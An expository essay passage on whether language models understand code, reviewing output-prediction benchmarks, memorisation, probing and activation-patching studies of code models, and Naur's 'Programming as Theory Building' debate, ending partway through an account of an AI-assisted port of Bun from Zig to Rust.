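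The difference between tracing and understanding is clearer in long runs. Suppose `apply_discount` receives 1,000 prices that alternate between 50 and 120, with a limit of 100. Tracing them would take more than 3,000 steps. Someone who sees how the loop works would notice that each pair of prices adds 158 to the total, and multiply by 500 to get 79,000. The same reasoning gives a total of 39,550 after 501 prices, which are 250 pairs and one more 50. This shortcut depends on how the parts of the function combine, so it shows more structural comprehension than a full trace would.

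Recognising a famous algorithm and recalling its formula is also a shortcut, but one much closer to pattern completion. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities. In a side experiment, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol a helpful fact about each of 12 hard programs, such as a rule for how a value changes on each pass through a loop. Correct answers rose only from 24 to 26 out of 36. The model may have already worked out such facts, or its mistakes may have had other causes, but 12 programs are too few to tell.

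### Explaining something without being able to use it

Some evidence suggests that how well a model summarises code doesn't always match how well it predicts what the code returns, which would mean the two tasks don't measure the same ability. This evidence is less direct than people sometimes claim.

*Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models on a form of code that people rarely read. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, often translates it first into an intermediate representation that spells out every comparison, jump and use of memory. The models had to summarise the intermediate versions of 164 short C++ programs and say whether each program would pass each of several tests. GPT-4 judged every test correctly for 72% of the programs from the source code, but for only 36% from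 the intermediate version. Code Llama fell from 80% to 27%.

The summaries were also weak. The models usually identified a function's inputs and outputs but often left out its loops and conditions. One program deletes strings of odd length and sorts the rest. A model tracing the code recognised the sorting but left out the deletion. "Sorts a list of strings" would sound like a reasonable summary, which makes this kind of error easier to miss in a summary. Jiang and colleagues scored the summaries by word overlap, and very few scored highly, so their results show that the models were weak at both describing and executing the code.

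In 35 of the 164 cases, GPT-4 guessed from a function's name or from the pattern of the expected results. The expected results came from a published set and are true of a correct program, so a model that assumed the program did what its name suggested would usually have been right to answer "pass".

A cleaner comparison, in CruxEval, suggests that a model can get much better at writing code without getting better at following it. WizardCoder 34B is a version of Code Llama with further training on material from OpenAI's models. This training raised the share of programming problems it solved from 53.7% to 73.2%. But Gu and colleagues found that WizardCoder was not significantly better than Code Llama at predicting what code returns.

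Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make the general case for a gap between explaining and applying in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They named the phenomenon after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. They argue that a short exam can show that a person understands something because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will find the mistake. If models misunderstand things in other ways, they can pass an exam designed for people without understanding the subject. For the same reason, a model that writes that a function takes 10% off prices above the limit may not be able to say what happens to a price of 120, though a student who writes this nearly always can.

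To measure the gap, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models failed 40% of the time at producing and at editing, and they classified about 27.5% of the examples wrongly. The reported rate for classifying is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

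GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered that it didn't.

The main weakness of the study is that no people did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but examples don't show how common such mistakes are. Many people can define the sunk-cost fallacy, persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it, and still miss it in an internet forum post, the kind of text the models had to classify. One correct definition may also be weak evidence of understanding, even in a person. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by also requiring several correct classifications before they credited a model with the concept, and the models' later answers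 improved only modestly.

The models are now old, and none of the concepts came from programming. The results make a gap between describing and executing code more plausible, but they don't measure it. Code would suit the experiment well, because researchers can find the right answer by running the program instead of asking expert judges. A researcher could take functions that a model has summarised correctly and count how often the model then gets a boundary case wrong, such as a price of exactly 100.

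### What a model might remember

Most of these tests use public programs, so a correct answer may come partly from memory. In *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"* (2025), Al Sweigart, who writes books about programming, describes giving ChatGPT a 170-line game he had written. He had replaced every variable and function name with a short, meaningless one, such as `m()` or `ww`. Both GPT-4o and GPT-5 correctly identified it as a Memory game, in which players look for matching pairs. Sweigart notes that the code had long been on the internet, so the models may have recognised it instead of working it out.

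Sweigart's test would be more informative if he changed the game's rules. Suppose the game required three matching tiles instead of two, and he asked what happens when a player turns over a matching pair. A model answering from memory of the original would probably say that the pair stays face up.

Memory can help a model in several ways, some of which matter more than others. A model might remember a particular result, which would explain why GPT-4o sometimes gave the old output after Le and colleagues changed a program's inputs.

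Remembering a program helps much less when the model has to predict its output for a new input. Gu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on nearly 140,000 examples like those in CruxEval. Half of these examples used functions from the test, but with other inputs. The model's accuracy on the test still levelled off below 70%. But a model that remembers a program could summarise it well, because the same description is correct whatever the input.

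A model might also know the algorithm without having seen the program. Chen and colleagues wrote new inputs for their cases, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out familiarity with the code or its algorithm. They did not measure how much familiarity helped.

### Private code, new languages and altered rules

Researchers have several ways to reduce the role of memory, and each one leaves something for the model to fall back on.

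| Remedy | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs for a published program | A remembered result | The model may know the program or its algorithm |
| Newly written private code | Any memory of this program | The model may know the algorithm and recognise common parts |
| A rare language | Most of the practice that a popular language provides | The model may know the algorithm, or may fail only because it never learned the language |
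| An invented language, with its rules supplied | Habits attached to particular symbols | The model may recognise the algorithm from the arrangement of the code |
| A familiar language with altered rules | Success through habit, which now gives wrong answers | A low score may reflect confusion that people would share |
| Programs generated at random | Remembered programs and algorithms | The code is unlike anything people write |

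Private code is the most practical choice for someone who has to judge a model on their own software. The code has to be private as well as new, because programmers constantly copy older public code into new programs. Much of a private program will still be routine, so the most useful questions are about rules unique to the business.

Changing the rules of the programming language is a harder test. The best-known early example is *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), whose tasks included a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. If `prices` is the list 50, 120, 80, then `prices[1]` is 120 in ordinary Python and 50 in the altered version. Gu and colleagues list such rule changes among the known causes of failure in language models.

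*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* lets us compare an altered language with an invented one. The researchers gave models the formal rules of a small C-based language and short programs with random strings as variable names, then asked for the final values. In one version, familiar operators swapped meanings, so that `+` subtracted, `*` divided and `>` meant "less than". Under those rules, `apply_discount` would return about −264.44 for the usual input. In another version, characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords, so the model had not already learned other meanings for them in code. The table gives the percentage of programs for which each model gave the correct final values.

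| Model | Ordinary rules | Unfamiliar symbols | Traded meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, answering at once | 29 | 12 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with written steps | 77 | 56 | 8 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 94 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 94 | 97 |

The two rows for Qwen2.5 are relevant to the debate about written working. Writing out its steps raised the model's score from 29% to 77% under the ordinary rules, but hardly helped when the operators had swapped meanings, where it still failed 92% of the time. If the model had been mechanically applying the rules in the prompt, writing out the steps should have worked about equally well in both cases. A person with the rules to hand would also be unlikely to fail that often. The model probably kept using the meanings it had learned in training.

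Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, did follow the new rules, so language models do not inevitably rely on habit. But when the researchers asked for a complete record of every rule applied and every change of value, Gemini got only 25% of the records exactly right, whether the rules were ordinary or the meanings were traded. It may have reached many of its correct answers by a less formal method than full simulation, although a single error in a long record made the whole record count as a failure.

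The same researchers also generated programs at random, with a median length of 794 lines. They compared these with programs that a language model had translated from contest solutions, which had a median length of 106 lines. A typical run took about the same number of steps in both sets, 190 and 180. When operators kept their ordinary meanings and no rules were supplied, Gemini's accuracy was 91% on the translated programs and 73% on the random ones. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 94% to 57%, and that of QwQ 32B, a smaller open model, fell from 82% to 16%.

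The pattern-completion reading predicts a fall like this, because the code became much stranger while the number of steps stayed nearly the same. But the random programs were also more than seven times as long and far more deeply nested, which could also explain the fall, since the models had to find the few lines that mattered among hundreds. Testing the models on random programs of about 100 lines would help separate the two explanations. Gemini's 73% is hard to attribute to memory, because there was no earlier program or known algorithm to recall.

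## Looking for the program inside the model

When a program has no earlier version for the model to recall, a correct answer about it is good evidence of understanding under the ability standard. The internal-model standard also concerns how the model reached the answer, and outputs alone can't establish that, as Block's lookup table illustrates.

Researchers can record every number that a neural network computes, change some of them and run the network again. This requires access to the model's parameters, so they mostly study small open models rather than the leading commercial ones.

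### How a probe works

A language model has a long list of activations for each token, and every layer updates that list using the lists for earlier tokens. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off these activations. Suppose the property is whether a comparison such as `price > limit` comes out true. The researcher has the model read thousands of programs that contain comparisons, records its activations just after each one, and runs the programs to find the right labels. A basic probe then computes

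*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *w*·*h* is the weighted sum of the activations, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the probability that the comparison is true. Training adjusts *w* and *b* but does not change the language model. If the probe is also accurate on programs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about whether the comparison is true.

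The main risk is that the probe may compute the property itself. A model might only copy the price and the limit into two of its activations. For a price of 120 and a limit of 100, *h* is then (120, 100). A probe with weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of −0.5 gets a sum of 19.5, so *p* is almost 1. For a price of 50 the sum is −50.5 and *p* is almost 0, and for a price of exactly 100 the sum is −0.5, so *p* is below one half. The probe is right every time, although the model hasn't compared the price with the limit. Probes with layers of their own can do far more of the computation themselves.

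### A robot on a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024, first released in 2023) set out to separate what a model represents from what a probe computes. They use a version of Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. This version has five operations (`move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`) and no variables, loops or conditions, so every operation runs once, in order.

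The experiment began like this:

1. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations and ran each one on five random grids of 8 by 8 squares.
2. They wrote out each example as text, with the five starting grids and their final grids first and the program after them.
3. They trained a model with 350 million parameters, from scratch, to predict the next token of these texts.
4. They gave the model 10,000 new sets of starting and final grids and had it write a program for each.

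The training texts never show a grid partway through a program. If the robot faces north and the program starts with `turnRight`, nothing in the text records that it then faces east.

For the first half of training, only about 10% of the model's programs were correct. At one point it wrote `pickMarker` nine times no matter what the grids looked like. Its programs then became more varied, and accuracy reached 25% about three quarters of the way through. In the last quarter it rose to 92.4%.

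Jin and Rinard recorded the model's activations as it wrote each operation. They trained probes to predict from these activations which way the robot faced at that moment, where it was relative to its starting square, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. They combined the three accuracies into one score with a geometric mean. At the end of training, the basic probe scored 63.2%, and a probe with two extra layers scored 82.3%. During the second half of training, the scores rose and fell closely with the share of correct programs and accounted for 82% to 90% of the variation in that share.

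However, the model's activations might have held only a list of the starting grids and the operations so far, and the probe might have worked out where the robot was. Jin and Rinard explain that a common check on probes, seeing how well they learn random labels, wouldn't help here because random labels destroy the structure that such a probe would exploit. Instead, they changed the meanings of the operations. In one version, they swapped left and right. In another, they changed all five operations, so that `turnRight` moved the robot forward and `move` turned it left. They kept the model's programs and activations, worked out where the robot would have been under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict that. If the activations held only a list of operations, the new probes should have done just as well as the old ones.

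| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One extra layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two extra layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every score fell, which is good evidence that the activations held more than a list, but it is harder to say how much more. The most powerful probe still scored 76.1% on meanings the model had never encountered, so it must have either done much of the interpreting itself or converted the robot's real position into the altered one. The scores in the last column may also have fallen because the altered meanings leave more to keep track of. Under the real meanings, the two marker operations don't affect any of the three facts, but under the altered meanings, every operation turns or moves the robot. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, and it lowered the scores by only 1.7 to 5.9 points.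 However, Jin and Rinard point out that the swapped path is often a mirror image of the real one. A probe could therefore recover it from the real position, which would make the fall too small.

They also suggest that the activations contain information about operations the model hasn't written yet, but the evidence is weak. Someone who knew the robot's current state and assumed it wouldn't change would predict the next state correctly 83.9% of the time and the one after 75.6% of the time. The best probe scored 79.2% and 77.3%. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage because it also has to work out the current state, but the probe's only lead is 1.7 points, on the second prediction.

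The main result counts against Bender and Koller's condition for learning from tests, since nobody equipped this model to interpret its examples. We can infer much less from it about a model that summarises 3,000 lines of Python, because Karel in this form has no values to track beyond the state of one small grid, and the model was writing programs rather than reading them. Jin and Rinard also changed what the probes had to predict but never changed the activations, so their experiment can't show whether the model used the information that the probes found.

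### What variables do in ordinary code

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) tested five open, general-purpose models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on real code. It looked for variable roles, Jorma Sajaniemi's classification of how programmers use variables. In `apply_discount`, `total` is a gatherer, because it accumulates contributions, and `limit` is a fixed value. A variable that goes up by 1 on each pass through a loop is a stepper, and one that keeps the highest price so far is a most-wanted holder. Gatherers and steppers can both change by addition, so a model that relied only on the plus sign would confuse them.

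An automatic analysis labelled the role of each variable in 126,926 files in five programming languages. People checked 660 of the variables and found that the labels were considerably better for some roles than for others.

The researchers then tested basic probes on pairs of similar variables, only one of which had the role in question. The probes' average precision, which measures how well they rank variables with the role above those without it, was 0.90. Giving every variable the same score would result in 0.50, and a perfect ranking would result in 1. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the variable's name and on the text of the code before it. The probes beat both for every role and every model, though sometimes narrowly. For most-wanted holders, the probes scored 0.95, while the classifier trained on the text of the code scored 0.90. Giving the variables neutral names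 lowered a related measure by less than two points, so a variable's name explains little of the probes' success.

A harder test paired each program with an edited version in which the variable no longer had the role. Changing `total = total + price` to `total = price`, for example, would leave `total` holding only the latest price. In 1,698 such pairs, the probes scored the original higher 81% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the classifier that used the text. But the probes also classed 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role. A probe might score the original at 0.95 and the edited version at 0.80, which ranks them correctly but puts both above a threshold of 0.5.

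The activations changed when the behaviour changed, but much of what the probes detected was probably how code tends to look when the role is common in it. The thresholds may have caused part of the error, since the researchers set them on an easier task that used pairs of different variables instead of edited copies.

The probes' success also depended on where the researchers read the activations. The probes ranked the edited pairs little better than chance at the variable's name (50% to 59%), but reached 79% to 92% at the end of the statement. This makes sense because these models process code from left to right, so at the first `total` in `total = total + price`, they haven't yet reached the addition.

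### Trying to steer with what the probes found

If a model uses its information about roles, changing that information should change what it does. Vasson and colleagues tested this while three of the models wrote solutions to short programming problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction, a pattern of change across the activations. They added the direction associated with a role to make the role more likely, or removed it to make the role less likely.

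Removing a direction often removed the role, but usually broke the program too:

| Model | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and the program passed its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 of 91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 of 109 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 of 187 |

Removing the chosen directions produced changes of role with passing tests 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more often than removing random directions, and adding them did so 0.9 to 1.9 points more often than adding random ones. All six confidence intervals included zero, so the chosen directions were not clearly more effective than random ones. Some individual results were striking. In one hand-picked case, adding the direction for a most-wanted holder turned a program that only returned 0 into a working search for the most common item in a list.

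The experiment shows that a direction can be associated with a role without being a good way to control it. It doesn't show that the models ignore roles when they write code. A model could spread a role across many features, so that changing one has little specific effect. The task is also demanding, because to remove the gatherer from a program that adds up prices and still pass the tests, a model has to find another way to compute the sum.

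### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching is more precise than steering because it replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activations at one token and one layer with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", those activations held enough information to change it; if not, the information was elsewhere.

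The two prompts could be copies of `apply_discount` that differ only in whether they use `>` or `<`. If a model answers 238 for one copy and 237 for the other, a researcher can look for the activations that turn one answer into the other.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) used this method in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* to follow a value through a small model. They trained the model from scratch on 17-line programs. Every line except the last sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the model has to give the value of the variable named on the last line. For example, if a program contains `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, the value of `z` is 8. These chains of assignments have up to four links, and the programs also contain chains that don't affect the answer.

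The model learned in three phases. At first it had learned only that the answer should be a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then began to answer with the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This raised its accuracy to 56%, because the longer chains tended to start near the top. Much later in training, its accuracy climbed above 99.9%, regardless of where the answer was or how long the chain was.

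To find out how, the researchers reran each program with a different starting digit and copied activations from that run into the original one. In most programs, the digit moved along the chain from one line to the next through successive layers of the model. The researchers also found separate groups of directions that represented digits and variable names. Swapping only the digit directions changed the answer as intended 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87%. The model therefore used these activations to produce its answers. The account is incomplete because the researchers lost track of the digit partway along the four-link chains.

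The finished model kept the shortcut from the earlier phase. When the answer was on the first line, the model still sent that digit to the end after just one layer. It used the general method when the shortcut would have failed. The same small network therefore exploited a pattern in some cases and traced the program in others, which no one could have known from its 99.9% accuracy alone. The researchers' probes also suggested that it kept only the information it needed for following chains, not a full record of the program's variables.

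### An answer the model can't use yet

Models trained only on toy programs may work differently from general-purpose ones. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 existing models, mainly the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using short Python programs whose result was always a single digit.

At each layer, the researchers checked whether a basic probe could read the right digit from the activations at the end of the prompt. They also checked whether the model itself could use those activations, by moving them into a new run whose prompt contained the question but not the code and letting the remaining layers finish. If the model then produced the right digit, it must have come from the moved activations.

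When both checks succeeded, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it. Probes at 28 layers have many chances to be right by luck, but the main findings held when the researchers required two or three correct layers in a row. This measurement may still overstate the delay, because the later layers can access the code in an ordinary run, so the model might be able to use a partly formed answer that is useless without the code.

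A wrong output could have different causes. When the researchers increased the arithmetic in a program from two steps to four, the model more often formed a usable right answer and then gave a wrong one (47.5% of cases, up from 25.4%). When they increased the depth of nested function calls from one to three, its errors usually came from never forming a usable answer.

The researchers then took cases in which the model had formed a usable answer but lost it, and reinserted the earlier activations at a slightly later point. This restored the right output in 47.8% of these cases. A model can therefore work out the right answer and still give a wrong one, which is a reason not to read too much into a single mistake on an output-prediction test.

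Chen, Guo and colleagues also compared programs that did the same calculation either in a loop or as a series of separate lines. The probes could detect the answer at about the same layer in both, but the answer became usable more often with the loop. The separate lines have no jumps to follow, so they should be no harder to trace. The loop may have helped because real programs contain far more loops than long runs of repeated lines, though the researchers didn't test this.

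They traced part of the difference to two late layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Copying part of those layers' output from the loop run into the other run closed 82.6% of the gap in the scores for the right digit. But it corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers, so the 82.6% figure overstates the effect. Copying the same part from an unrelated program closed 29.5% of the gap and corrected no wrong answers.

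### When the name and the code disagree

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues applied activation patching to the dispute over names. They wrote three versions each of 45 short Python functions. In the first version, the code did what its name or comment suggested. In the second, they changed a word of the name or comment, such as "even" to "odd". In the third, they changed the code instead. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then predicted each function's output.

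The models were right 73% to 89% of the time when the words and the code agreed, and 33% to 64% when they didn't. Many of the wrong answers matched what the misleading words implied. These figures overstate how often such conflicts mislead models, because the researchers kept only functions that had misled at least one of the four models.

They then swapped activations between the versions and measured how far each swap moved the model's preference from one answer towards the other. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch. Suppose the model's score for 238 is 2 points higher than its score for 237 in one run, and 3 points lower in the other. If a swap takes the second run from 3 points lower to 1 point higher, it covers 4 of the 5 points between the two runs, so its effect is 0.8.

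| Where the swap was made | Layers with the strongest effect | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | About 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens further on | About 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| The last token before the answer | About 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

The effects near 1 are expected, because replacing a word's activations in the second layer is almost the same as replacing the word, and by the last few layers the final token largely holds the answer. The middle row is more informative. In one example, the changed word was "odd", and its effect appeared at the `0` in the code that tests whether a number is even. The model's activations for a piece of code reflected how the surrounding words described it. This helps explain how a wrong name can lead a model to a wrong answer even when its input includes the code that contradicts the name.

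Changes to the code affected the answer through much the same sequence of stages as changes to the words, so the models were using both. When the models wrote tests for the functions instead of predicting outputs, Abdelsalam and colleagues found a similar sequence, with an extra stage in the part of the test that the model had already written.

### Present, used, and used in a summary

These experiments support claims of different strength. Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting anything. It can also affect one task, such as predicting an output, without affecting another.

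| Claim about the information | What would support it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It is present | A probe finds it and does better than the text alone, or than probes for altered meanings | Jin and Rinard; Vasson and colleagues |
| The model uses it to answer a question about the code | Changing the activations changes the answer in the expected way | Wu and colleagues; Chen, Guo and colleagues; Abdelsalam and colleagues |
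| The model uses it to write a summary | Changing the activations changes the summary in the expected way | None known |

No published study appears to have tested the claim in the last row, although that claim matters most for a summary of 3,000 lines of code. Some studies have come close. For example, *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) measured which parts of the code influenced models' summaries. Its method doesn't need access to a model's inner workings, so it can show that a line influenced the summary but not how the model interpreted that line.

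*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) examined two models and found that their middle layers represent code similarly across programming languages and retain less detail about syntax. Using those layers to guide further training improved the models' summaries of code in languages with little training data. This suggests that the middle layers contain information useful for summaries, but it doesn't show what information a model uses when it writes one. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found English words and programming keywords in the intermediate layers of models working with code, which is evidence of shared concepts but not of understanding any particular program.

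Yin and colleagues also give an example of why it is risky to assume that a model uses part of its network for a task just because that part is active during the task. An existing method had labelled certain neurons, the individual units of the network, as specific to Python. Switching them off reduced one model's success at writing Python by 7.7%, but its success at writing JavaScript by 36.4%.

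Abdelsalam and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to summaries, which are longer than a single output and harder to score. Their experiment with tests suggests a way to address this. They cut off each model-written test just before the expected value and measured how swapped activations affected the model's choice of that value. For a summary, the prompt could contain `apply_discount` followed by "Adds up a list of prices, taking 10% off each price", so that the model has to continue with a word such as "above" or "below". A researcher would put activations from the version with `<` into the run with `>` and see whether "above" changed to "below". The same swap could be tried while the model predicts the code's output.

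If the swap changed the predicted total but not the word, the model would have used the comparison to predict the total but not to write its summary. If it changed neither, the search for the right activations would have to continue, since the information may be elsewhere. The experiment would be particularly useful on mutated programs that a model describes as if they were normal, because it could show whether the model failed to represent the change, or represented it and wrote the usual description anyway.

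Activation patching would be much harder to use on long programs. It works best on two texts that match token for token except at one point, and a single fact about a 3,000-line program may depend on code in dozens of places.

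## Asking why the program is as it is, and having it changed

Even a complete account of a model's activations could not explain why the shop takes 10% off its expensive items, because the code contains the figure but not the reason for it. Two kinds of test are relevant to the purpose standard, which requires such reasons: asking a model why the code is as it is, and having the model change it.

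### Naur's theory of a program

The purpose standard owes most to Peter Naur, who argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers mainly produce knowledge, and that code and documentation are by-products. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has such a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. They must also recognise where its general laws apply. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, knows that force equals mass times acceleration and recognises that pendulums and planets are both cases of it.

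Naur based his argument on two cases. In one, a team had written a compiler, and another team wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The new team had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the original team. Even so, several of the additions it proposed ignored what the compiler could already do and would have ruined its simple structure. Each time, the original team saw the problem at once and suggested a simple solution. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the original team's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

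The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time since its design. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't imagine any further documentation that would help. Programmers elsewhere, who had the documentation and full guidance, kept running into problems that the first group solved easily.

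Naur concluded that a programmer's theory goes beyond the documents in at least three ways:

| What the programmer can do | A question about `apply_discount` | What someone with only the code could say |
|---|---|---|
| Relate the program to the world | Which customers get this discount? | Somebody buys things, to judge by the names |
| Justify each part | Why 10%, and why nothing off an item exactly at the limit? | Only guesses |
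| Respond to a demand for change | How can the shop stop dearer items from ending up cheaper? | Several changes that would work, but not which one suits the shop |

The last question concerns the item marked 105 that costs 94.50, less than an item marked 100. One programmer might take 10% off only the part of each price above the limit. Another might keep the discount but never let it bring a price below the limit, by writing `price = max(limit, price * 0.9)`. Both changes solve the problem, but for the usual prices and limit the first gives a total of 248 and the second 238. If the shop has promised a customer 10% off every item above the limit, the first change breaks that promise on all of those items, and the second only on those marked below about 111.11. Naur argues that a change can be correct in many ways, and that only someone with the theory can tell which of them belongs in the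 program.

Naur's most controversial claim is that rebuilding a theory from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible", so new programmers have to work alongside people who already have the theory. He calls a program dead once the last of those people leaves, even if it still runs, and he would rather have a new team write it again. He softens this slightly by adding that reviving the program would be costly and might produce a theory different from the original.

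The two cases don't support so strong a claim. The facilities that the new compiler team overlooked were "discussed at length in its documentation", so the team failed to use what was written down. In the monitoring case, the difference might come from years of practice rather than from knowledge that can't be written down. Naur also argues from principle that to modify a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does. He thinks nobody can state criteria for such resemblances, just as nobody can for faces or tunes. This is a stronger reason to doubt that a rulebook could hold a theory than to doubt that a language model could, since a model learns resemblances from examples without being given criteria.

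### The dispute over models

Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, an essay on his website Ratfactor, denies that models have theories of programs. He admits that he is arguing from authority. He says people build theories by doing the work, while models only take in the results of other people's work. He quotes Ryle, who compares building a theory to a farmer digging and levelling a path before he can stroll along it. Dave calls a model's apparent ability to explain a program and answer questions about it an illusion.

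The comparison suits a chatbot that only reads code better than it suits a coding agent, which does something much like digging when it opens files, makes a change, sees a test fail and tries something else. Naur also describes a theory by what its owner can do and explain, so anyone who calls correct explanations an illusion needs another criterion. Dave's criterion is where the ability came from, and he assumes that training on text can't produce a real theory. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that the understanding is more than an appearance, since its probes used an agent's activations to recover properties of the program the agent was editing.

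Sweigart, whose renamed game two models had identified, answers "sort of". He objects that nearly all the code he had models write contained mistakes, and that they needed repeated attempts even at small programs. He also doubted that they could cope with large systems, because the largest context windows he knew of held a couple of hundred thousand tokens. That figure is now dated, although even a million-token window can't hold the largest systems. The mistakes are weak evidence, because programmers who know their programs thoroughly make them too. The kind of mistake would be more informative, because a patch that duplicates something the program can already do, like those the new compiler team proposed, suggests a missing theory of the program, while a slip in arithmetic doesn't.

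In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the programmer Sean Goedecke says he thinks that agents build theories but can't keep them. One reason he thinks they build them is that they make changes that work, though he concedes that they might do this because the program resembles others in their training data, or because a partial theory is enough for one change. His other reason is that their logs are full of hypotheses about the system, which they test and revise, and he refuses to believe that anything could debug a million lines of code without doing this. The second reason is stronger, provided that the agent's edits depend on what it wrote in the log.

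Goedecke still relies on his own theory of the program to judge what his agents produce. He rejects about 80% of their output after a quick look because it doesn't fit his understanding of the system, and about half of the rest goes into a finished change. The resulting 10% isn't a success rate for the agents, since he often runs two or three at once.

He worries most that an agent starts each session with no memory of the last and so has to rebuild its theory every time. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) uses this lack of memory to argue, against Naur, that the theory must be stored outside agents' minds, mainly in the code. This shows that agents need an external record, but not that code can provide it. However the seven lines were arranged, they would not record a promise to a customer unless somebody also wrote it down in words. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*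 (2026) gives words a larger role. It accepts Naur's idea that the programmer has to hold the theory, but it also builds on the view that good prose can convey one.

### What a newcomer could learn

Naur's claim about documentation seems to rule out human newcomers understanding a program as well. In a later post, *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, Goedecke calls Naur "dead wrong" about this. He has taken over abandoned programs himself, by following one process from end to end and branching out from there with careful changes. He adds that nobody fully understands a very large system, so everyone who works on one has a partly wrong theory of it.

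Jani Hartikainen replied in CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) that learning a program is different from recovering its original theory. The thinking that led to the code isn't in the code, and Naur never denied that a newcomer could learn to work with it. This makes Naur's claim easier to defend but much weaker as an argument against models, which Hartikainen doesn't discuss. Requiring the original theory would also rule out human newcomers who have only the code, and if a new, workable theory is enough, Naur has given no reason why a model couldn't build one.

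Hartikainen also observes that a programmer who opens an unfamiliar web application already knows a lot about it from others. A model has the same advantage on a much larger scale. This fits Goedecke's experience that agents do well on ordinary programs and may struggle with truly strange ones.

Suppose an experienced programmer joins the shop and receives only the code of its billing program. She could trace the discounts and discover that the same limit decides which orders need a manager's approval, but she could not say why the discount is 10%. If she removed the limit because it looked arbitrary, she would be making a common human mistake. Jacob Kaplan-Moss, in a remark reposted by Willison (2024), describes new leaders who get rid of something that seems useless without finding out why it was there. So the programmer, like the model, would fail a test of purpose that supplied only code.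 Her advantage over the model is that she can ask the manager and will still remember the answer next month.

### Porting half a million lines

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript and TypeScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many leaks and crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's 535,496 lines in 11 days to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of these mistakes. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In a small outside check, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests the new version is in everyday use.

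Sumner was the only engineer supervising the work, which went roughly like this:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide.
2. Claude traced how long each stored piece of data had to stay in memory, and other sessions of Claude tried to find fault with its conclusions.
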